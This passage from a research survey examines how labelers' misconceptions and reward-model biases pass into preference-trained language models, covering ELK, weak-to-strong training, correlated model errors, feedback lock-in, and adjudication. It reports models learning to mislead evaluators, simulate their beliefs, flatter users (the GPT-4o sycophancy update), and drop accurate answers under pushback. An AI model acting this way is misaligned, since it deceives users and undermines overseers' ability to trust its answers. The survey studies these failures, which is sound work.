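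Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model and the full passages. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the passages. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short, and they doubt that it explains most of the effect there.

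*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source either. This reasonably describes some labeling work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these limits.

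The passage results therefore seem to show what happens when the judge can't identify the right answer. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy when the judge has the necessary information, even if the judge also favors persuasive writing. Labelers who believe a myth are in a worse position than the uninformed reward model because they start out favoring the wrong answer, even though they have all the text they need.

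### Newer reward models

The Claude 2 reward model dates from 2023, and its scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for current reward models. No published study appears to have repeated the test of 266 misconceptions on newer ones. The closest recent work, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested four open reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI model rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

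Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The reward models were close to people on agreement with the user, but the AI judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These questions asked about opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the result does not show that the judges would endorse a false statement.

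The study also suggests that reward models can turn a slight pattern in the labels into a stronger preference. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, on average over the five features. Further training on examples that marked the biased answer as worse reduced how often the models' choices conflicted with people's from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed roughly the same.

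Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human majority as correct, so their measure would miss a myth that both people and the reward model preferred.

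## Whether trained models follow the labels or their own knowledge

Scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, have usually gone up after preference training. One might expect assistants to repeat more popular falsehoods if labelers and reward models sometimes prefer them.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. They also called the improvement "small but significant", which fits with the doubling because GPT-3 started so low. Lin and colleagues found that only 18% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, and doubling a rate that low would still leave most questions without a useful true answer. Some of the gain in truthfulness may also come from caution. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give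 true but uninformative answers more than GPT-3 did, and such answers avoid repeating a myth without correcting it.

*WebGPT* (2021) reports that every size of OpenAI's web-searching model beat every size of GPT-3, and that larger versions gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. The model could look things up, so preference training can't account for all of the improvement. An early Anthropic model also beat GPT-3, apparently using only a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers.

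In an appendix, Lin and colleagues extrapolated from the early trend that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on this benchmark, compared with 95% for people. GPT-4 exceeded that score in 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark before preference training, and much better afterward.

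Developers now seldom report TruthfulQA scores, so it is harder to tell how often the models of 2026 endorse misconceptions. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have learned during pretraining which answers are scored as true. New questions about less familiar myths would be a better test.

Scores can rise even when some labels are wrong. Pretraining text includes textbooks and encyclopedias as well as folklore, so a model may have learned more about the brain than its labelers have. Most labels also reward accuracy, because the labelers are right on most questions. A model could therefore learn to answer accurately and correct myths in general, even the few myths that its labelers believe. But it could also learn to give whatever answer the labelers would approve.

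### Telling the truth or predicting the labeler

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrated this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system can predict what a camera in the vault will show after any plan it might carry out. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera showed a fake picture. The system's internal calculations would have to represent the theft, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

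The developers therefore train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to judge. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. But if the training labels include such a mistake, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistake.

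The earlier example of 900 ordinary questions and 100 about misconceptions shows how large this advantage can be. The table compares a model that always gives the true answer with one that always gives the answer most labelers believe.

| Training labels | Labels matched by the truth | Labels matched by majority belief |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler per item | 750 | 790 |
| Majority of 25 labelers | 901 | 998 |

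Collecting more votes removes random errors, which neither model could predict. This widens the gap between the two models from 40 items to 97, so cleaner labels give a stronger incentive to learn what labelers believe.

A model won't necessarily learn the rule that fits the labels better, because training may favor one rule from the start. Christiano and colleagues point out that if training favors the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will also do so when the labels contain few enough errors. They estimate that if a model needs only 10,000 examples to learn the translator, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be safe. They don't say how much higher the rate could go. The error rate in the thousand-question example is about 1 in 10.

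They suggest several ways to reduce the damage from bad labels. One is to penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. This would help with hard questions but not with misconceptions, since people who hold one are often confident. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong, which would give someone who believes the ten percent figure a reason to doubt it. A third is to find the few labels that most strongly push the model towards simulating people, and recheck or discard them. Labels about a popular myth are easier to recheck than labels about the vault, because experts already know the answer.

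Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They considered a model that is rewarded whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances. They proved that every such model must simulate the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because a model that answered honestly would lose reward on each of those mistakes.

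Their second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would sometimes be wrong elsewhere. A training method with no preference among equally capable models may then still produce a simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label simple programs as working or broken but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. We can't tell from the labels whether the model has learned to spot bugs or to predict the engineer's verdicts.

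The theorems don't show how often this happens. Real models fall short of perfect reward, and pretraining may make some rules easier to learn than others. Honesty also isn't enough to prevent misconceptions. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model itself considers most likely, so an honest model that had learned the ten percent myth from the internet would repeat it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using simulation. Developers would tell the model during training how reliable each evaluator is, and later ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. To learn how an ideal evaluator would judge common misconceptions, the model would probably need some examples from evaluators who don't share them.

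### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how closely a capable model follows bad labels. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small model took the place of the human labelers. They first trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

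share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

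The preference result is the least encouraging, and it is the closest to a company training a reward model. However, "correct" in that experiment meant matching the original human preferences, so a misconception shared by those people would have counted as correct. The experiment therefore shows how far a reward model copies a small model's errors, not human ones.

The students often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple neural networks. With plenty of data, the student first corrected wrong labels, but training for too long could undo some of the gain.

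Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that the student was also rewarded for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the smallest teacher, this raised the share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change might help when the student's own predictions correctly treat a myth as false, but it would reinforce the myth if the student confidently predicted that it was true.

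EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later found consistent gains on 21 language datasets with a small Qwen model and the larger Llama 3 8B. Most of its attempts to improve the method failed, but a version of the confidence reward showed some promise.

### Which errors a student copies

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of wrong labels while keeping the number of errors the same. They trained very simple student models to answer science questions from the internal activity of a larger model. In one version, the teacher that supplied the labels saw only part of the information available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the teacher. In another version, the researchers flipped labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than its training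 labels.

A third version combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, which means it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, much as a majority vote does.

Students copied the errors they could predict from the question itself. When the researchers put the errors on the longest questions, larger students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

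In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the teacher thought the answer was correct, and asked what the student thought. Students trained on these questions recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% without the added sentence. Rewarding confidence raised recovery to only about 5% with the sentence, compared with around 80% without it.

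Popular misconceptions are probably easy to copy too. A language model is trained on text in which many people repeat them, so it can predict that many labelers will accept the ten percent figure. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their student models had no comparable training in predicting smaller models, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human labelers. But language models are also trained on corrections of the myth, and there may be no equivalent corrections for a small model's errors.

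Later work on weak-to-strong training helps explain when a student can escape its teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. The guaranteed improvement therefore comes from disagreeing with the teacher. A model that agrees with its labelers about every myth gets no such guarantee on those questions.

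The student also needs to know something the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75% because each has knowledge the other lacks. If a labeler and a model both learned the ten percent myth from the same magazine articles, neither can correct the other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that two equally accurate teachers can differ in value because a student inherits only part of a teacher's error. By this reasoning, a company choosing between two groups of labelers should consider both how many mistakes they make and whether its model would copy them.

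### From easy items to hard ones

Labelers recognize many myths, so a model might learn to correct those and then also correct myths that the labelers believe. Burns and colleagues studied something similar in chess by training models only on easy puzzles with correct solutions and testing them on harder ones. The models improved somewhat on puzzles harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, although adding harder examples usually helped.

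These experiments suggest that the habit could spread to some extent, but they don't involve misconceptions. They also left the hard puzzles out of the training data, whereas preference data may include wrong labels for the myths that labelers find hard to judge. A model would then have to generalize from the easy items despite direct evidence that labelers want the myth.

### Finding coherent labels without people

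*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, internal coherence maximization, which uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that is coherent as a whole according to a pretrained model.

The search scores each possible set of labels as

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can guess each label from all the others. If the other labels mark accurate statements as true, for example, a model that knows the ten percent figure is a myth should expect the label "false" for it. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one question both correct. Without it, the search might give every statement the same label, which would be perfectly predictable.

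The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it based on the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

The table shows results for TruthfulQA, where the task was to judge whether an answer was true, and for Alpaca, a set of paired replies where the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless one. The last row shows results for an older method that also uses no human labels.

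| Source of labels or method | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Correct benchmark labels | 92.0% | not tested |
| Human preference labels | not tested | 65.5% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Internal coherence maximization | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0% | 53.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the method nearly matched training on correct labels. The researchers didn't compare it with training on crowd workers' labels there, so this doesn't show that it beats people on misconceptions. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels, but the test counted the majority choice of four people as correct, so a model that made the same error as most of them would have been scored as correct. The human training labels came from only one person per pair, so the method may have won partly by avoiding that person's random errors.

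The TruthfulQA result is still encouraging. Most of the false answers are common misconceptions, so a search that had settled on popular belief instead of truth would have scored badly. But the model may have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Wen and colleagues consider this less worrying because the untrained Llama model scored only about 60% when asked directly, and because they had changed the format of the questions. Even so, a model might do badly at an unfamiliar task and still draw on remembered answers once it understood the task. The search could also have used stylistic clues that help separate TruthfulQA's true and false answers, such as whether an answer opens with a negation.

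Labels from internal coherence maximization worked better than correct labels with the same number of random errors added. This seems to conflict with Burns's weak-to-strong experiments, where student models performed best when the label errors were random. The difference may come from the amount of data, since Wen and colleagues put the labeled examples in the model's prompt, which holds too few for random errors to cancel out. They suspect that their labels worked better because the labels matched the model's own concept of a correct answer, which would help only where that concept is right.

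The method can't find a concept that the model wouldn't already use to tell the examples apart. In a test on poems where the "better" one always mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Truth and popular belief are both much more familiar concepts to the model, so the method might find popular belief instead of truth.

### When another feature is easier to find

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and other co-authors introduced in 2022, looks for truth in a model's internal activity. It turns each statement into a pair, one version ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If those probabilities are p and q, training minimizes

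(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory claims. The second is smallest when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving both a probability of one half. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so any feature that reliably distinguishes the two versions would satisfy it, including whether most people would agree with a claim.

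Farquhar and co-authors demonstrated this weakness in 2023. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the probe could learn to detect agreement with that character instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on this problem. Some used no labels, and others learned from easy labeled examples, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger.

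In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. The character's opinion therefore influenced the methods' choices but didn't fully determine them.

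Political leaning had a stronger effect. The researchers used the methods to classify fact-checked public statements as true or false. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many directions in the model's internal activity instead of relying on one. Even the probe trained to detect truth on easy number comparisons followed political leaning. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that may have lacked the information needed to tell whether many of the statements were true, which would have made their political leaning easier to detect than their accuracy.

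Because internal coherence maximization takes a lot of compute, Canavan and colleagues instead tested a less demanding, related method that repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. The two methods had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. The method they tested also followed political leaning.

They list human beliefs among the features that might stand out more than truth, but none of their tests used popular belief as the competing feature. To separate truth from popularity, such a test would need some statements that are false but widely believed, such as the ten percent figure, and some that are true but widely doubted, such as the claim that the world has fewer than 10 billion people. It would also need true statements that most people accept and false ones that most reject. The results would show whether a method intended to find the truth does so or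 instead finds what most people think.

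## AI labelers and feedback loops

AI models now make many of the comparisons that crowd workers used to make, and write some of the answers that later models learn to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning as using ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Whether this removes shared human errors depends on what the labeling model has learned. A model that has learned that the ten percent figure is a myth would do better than the three labelers who believed it. SAFE, the AI rater that checks each fact by searching for it, was right four times as often as human annotators when the two disagreed.

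An AI labeler has learned from text that people wrote, and usually from people's judgments too, so it may share their misconceptions. If it does, it will tend to make the same mistake on every relevant item. Disagreement among human labelers sometimes warns of such mistakes. For example, a project that recruited in both Sweden and Greece would get a split vote on a common myth about antibiotics. A company that relies on one AI model loses that warning, though it could try to get it back by polling several models.

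### Polling several models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling helps when answers can't be checked automatically. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of two-option questions: BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense), questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a benchmark of expert-level questions), and questions about events after the models' training. For each question, they sampled 25 answers from each model at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how much the answers vary). The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote among 25, at the higher temperature.

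| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% → 61% | not reported | 53% → 54% | 27% → 29% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 50% → 49% | 10% → 12% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 49% → 45% | 12% → 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 50% → 50% | 28% → 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 52% → 52% | 21% → 20% |

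The researchers also tried four other rules: taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted. They then pooled the answers from all five models, for 125 votes per question. No rule consistently beat a single answer.

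With 100 questions in most sets, each majority figure has a margin of error of at least seven points, so most of the differences could be chance. The large drops on Com2Sense are too big to be chance, but voting doesn't easily explain them either. For the majority to do so much worse than the average answer, the two GPT-oss models must have answered correctly about 40% of the time even on the questions where their majority was wrong. Votes that close should often change when the models answer again, yet the most common answer on Com2Sense differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The researchers left unreadable answers out of the vote and counted ties as "false", which may have contributed to the drops.

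The results on future events are weak evidence about misconceptions, because voting can't supply knowledge that none of the models has. None of the four sets targeted popular myths, either. The study is good evidence that polling doesn't reliably raise accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often a panel of models would endorse the ten percent figure.

Its most striking result is an accuracy of 5.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, where guessing would give 50%. That is two correct answers out of only 35 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The selection of questions matters more than the small sample. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the exam's makers tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

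For yes-or-no questions, this filter alone can push accuracy far below 50%. Suppose experts submit 200 questions, and all models make the same guess on each. If half the guesses are right, the filter removes those 100 questions, and any similar model scores 0% on the rest. If each model guessed independently, a new model would still score 50%. The low score suggests that the five models share errors with the models used for screening, but it doesn't show that models are usually wrong on expert questions. Reversing the models' answers also works well on questions chosen this way. The opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on this set, but no more often than chance on the others.

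### The same wrong answers

The mathematics results are more direct evidence of shared errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on a question in the MATH benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Chance would rarely produce this, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem could be almost any number. But models may agree because a mistake is a natural one, such as dropping a minus sign, or because the answer key is wrong and capable models all reach the correct answer.

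Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale. They used two public leaderboards, of 71 and 349 models, which record each model's answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also choose those more often.

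Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel of weak models with a panel of strong ones should therefore reduce errors, but the whole panel will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, a judge answers 800 correctly and the model it grades answers 700 correctly. Both are right on 650 and both are wrong on 150. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers. It also rejects the model's 50 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 74%, although its real accuracy is 70%. In the actual data,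 judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In training, a judge like this would reward a model for sharing the judge's mistakes and penalize it for correcting them.

Shared knowledge may not be the only reason models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to similar built-in tendencies. A simpler habit, like choosing a letter that appears in the string, might explain some of the agreement. In either case, two models can agree without sharing any evidence.

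### Models that talk each other into a myth

AI labelers could also discuss a question before answering. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied how eight small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, change their confidence in a claim when shown another agent's confidence. The 45 claims included 15 widely believed falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar gave each model a chat in which it appeared to have already stated its confidence, then added the other agent's figure and calculated the model's new confidence from the probabilities it gave to each possible number.

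Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, the groups usually ended up confident in false claims, regardless of how the agents were connected. The two smallest models became more confident in true and false claims by similar amounts, so they were simply agreeing. Real groups of 12 agents gave similar results. After eight rounds, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73% confidence in false claims, and those based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 14%.

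The real groups discussed only two false claims, and the agents exchanged confidence levels without giving evidence. The researcher also assigned their starting levels, so a model that would normally reject a myth might begin partly confident in it. Larger models may behave differently. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model tended to accept whatever a claim asserted, but did not detect this bias in a 70-billion-parameter model.

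### The lock-in hypothesis

People who use AI models also write the text and give the ratings used to train later models. If a model repeats a myth, some of its users may come to believe it, and they could then pass it to the next model through their writing and ratings. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that such a loop can fix false beliefs in a population so firmly that new evidence no longer changes them.

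In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements with random, independent errors, and reports an estimate and a level of confidence to the AI system. The system combines the reports and sends the result to everyone. Each person treats that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier report. Their next report therefore counts the same measurements twice, and the system passes the inflated confidence on to everyone else.

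Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives each person's report, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the system's, where 1 means as much as one's own evidence. A trip from people to the system and back multiplies the circulating confidence by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon stop mattering. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has zero probability of converging on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the true value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and 50 round trips multiply confidence by about 14,000.

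The theorem leaves open how far from the truth the group ends up. The people in this model have no shared misconception, so their random errors partly cancel, and the group could become far too confident in an estimate that is nearly right. A shared misconception would presumably do more damage, because the early estimates would all be wrong in the same direction and later evidence could not correct them.

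The threshold may also be harder to reach than the example suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI system gave the reports a combined weight of 1, the product would equal λ₂, and the group would lock in only if people trusted the system more than their own evidence.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority", which summarized the agents' views. The agents and the authority were all the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for young people, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But these were mostly questions of opinion, and the agents were language models, which may agree with one another more readily than people do.

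### What the usage data can show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, focused on those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data.

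The first prediction had mixed support. On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support, since the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors like language and time. All six variants of this analysis linked new model versions to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure fell just short of significance.

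A sudden change in trend is better evidence of a model's influence than a gradual decline, because most other influences change slowly. But a new model version may also be better or worse at certain tasks, which could change what people use it for without changing what they believe. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred, and call for randomized experiments. The data also don't measure whether beliefs were true, and people could mention a narrower range of political ideas while becoming better informed. WildChat therefore offers early evidence that model updates affect what users write about, but no evidence that the loop has entrenched a particular misconception.

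### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case of users' approval changing a deployed model. The update, released on April 24 and 25, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much the ratings contributed on their own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

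The checks before release had a similar weakness, because users' approval had helped to train the model and also helped to justify releasing it. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The episode shows that rewarding approval can make a model more agreeable, whether or not the user is right, but not that the model learned any widely shared falsehood. Someone who thinks people use only ten percent of their brains might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees, but OpenAI published no figures on ratings of true and false answers.

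### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The loop could also reduce misconceptions, if models correct them and people then supply better labels. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conversations with GPT-4 Turbo could change the minds of people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and the model responded to those reasons over three rounds. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. The main analyses in the corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 believers. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

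The correction followed problems with the published data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results were similar in size and significance to the originals. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

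The original team also repeated the work with 2,193 new participants (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). In one experiment, average confidence in the conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in the control group. In the other, a conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning. Telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them worked about as well as the standard instructions. A single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so a labeler who read one good explanation might benefit too.

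The number of people who change sides affects labels more than how far confidence falls. In the experiment with the larger drop, 23% of those who had leaned towards the conspiracy theory leaned against it afterward. Suppose that 70% of labelers believe a myth and 23% of those believers change their minds. A majority of about 54% would still believe it, but the chance that most of a group of 25 labelers chose the myth would fall from 98% to about 65%. This is an illustration, since ordinary myths may be easier to correct than conspiracy theories that people find compelling. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI conversations also reduced other inaccurate beliefs.

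Models can promote conspiracy theories as effectively as they debunk them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across 3,996 people, the models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them, so training on such ratings could reward misleading answers. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. An accuracy instruction would help less if the model had learned the falsehood as fact.

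In the experiments that reduced false beliefs, researchers had instructed the model to challenge those beliefs. An assistant without that instruction may give way when a user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. People who believe a myth are the most likely to object to a correction, so they may also be the most likely to get an answer that confirms it.

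## Expert adjudication

Majority voting gives every labeler one vote, so someone who has read the research on the brain counts for no more than someone who remembers hearing in school that people use only ten percent of their brains. In adjudication, qualified people examine evidence and discuss their disagreements before settling on a label, so one well-supported objection can overturn a majority.

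### How adjudication works

Suppose a company asks three specialists to label the statement that people use only ten percent of their brains. Each first works alone and writes down a label, a reason and a source. Two mark the statement true and one marks it false, so the company flags it for discussion. The dissenter points to scans that show activity throughout the brain, and notes that damage to almost any area causes harm. The others can't find a study that supports the figure, so they change their labels. The company records "false" with the reason and the sources, whereas a majority vote on the initial labels would have recorded "true".

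The specialists need to work alone first because people who see an answer may simply accept it. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, one physician selected and edited grading criteria drafted by an AI model, and others then reviewed them. Two reviewers both approved 93.6% of the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* takes this as a sign that the first physician did good work, but not as a measure of how often physicians working independently would agree.

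Recording the reason for each decision lets other people check it and apply it to similar items. The company also needs a rule for items that stay unresolved. It can leave them out of the training data or label them "unsettled" so that a model learns to express uncertainty. Some projects let a senior expert decide, which is faster but lets one person's misconception determine the label. A vote would again let a widely shared misconception determine it.

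### Majority votes on retina photographs

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared adjudication with majority voting in medical imaging. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Three retina specialists graded photographs independently, then discussed each one they disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade. The table compares the final grades of 1,813 photographs with the majority's grades before discussion.

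| Final grade | Photographs | Majority agreed | Majority graded too low | Majority graded too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

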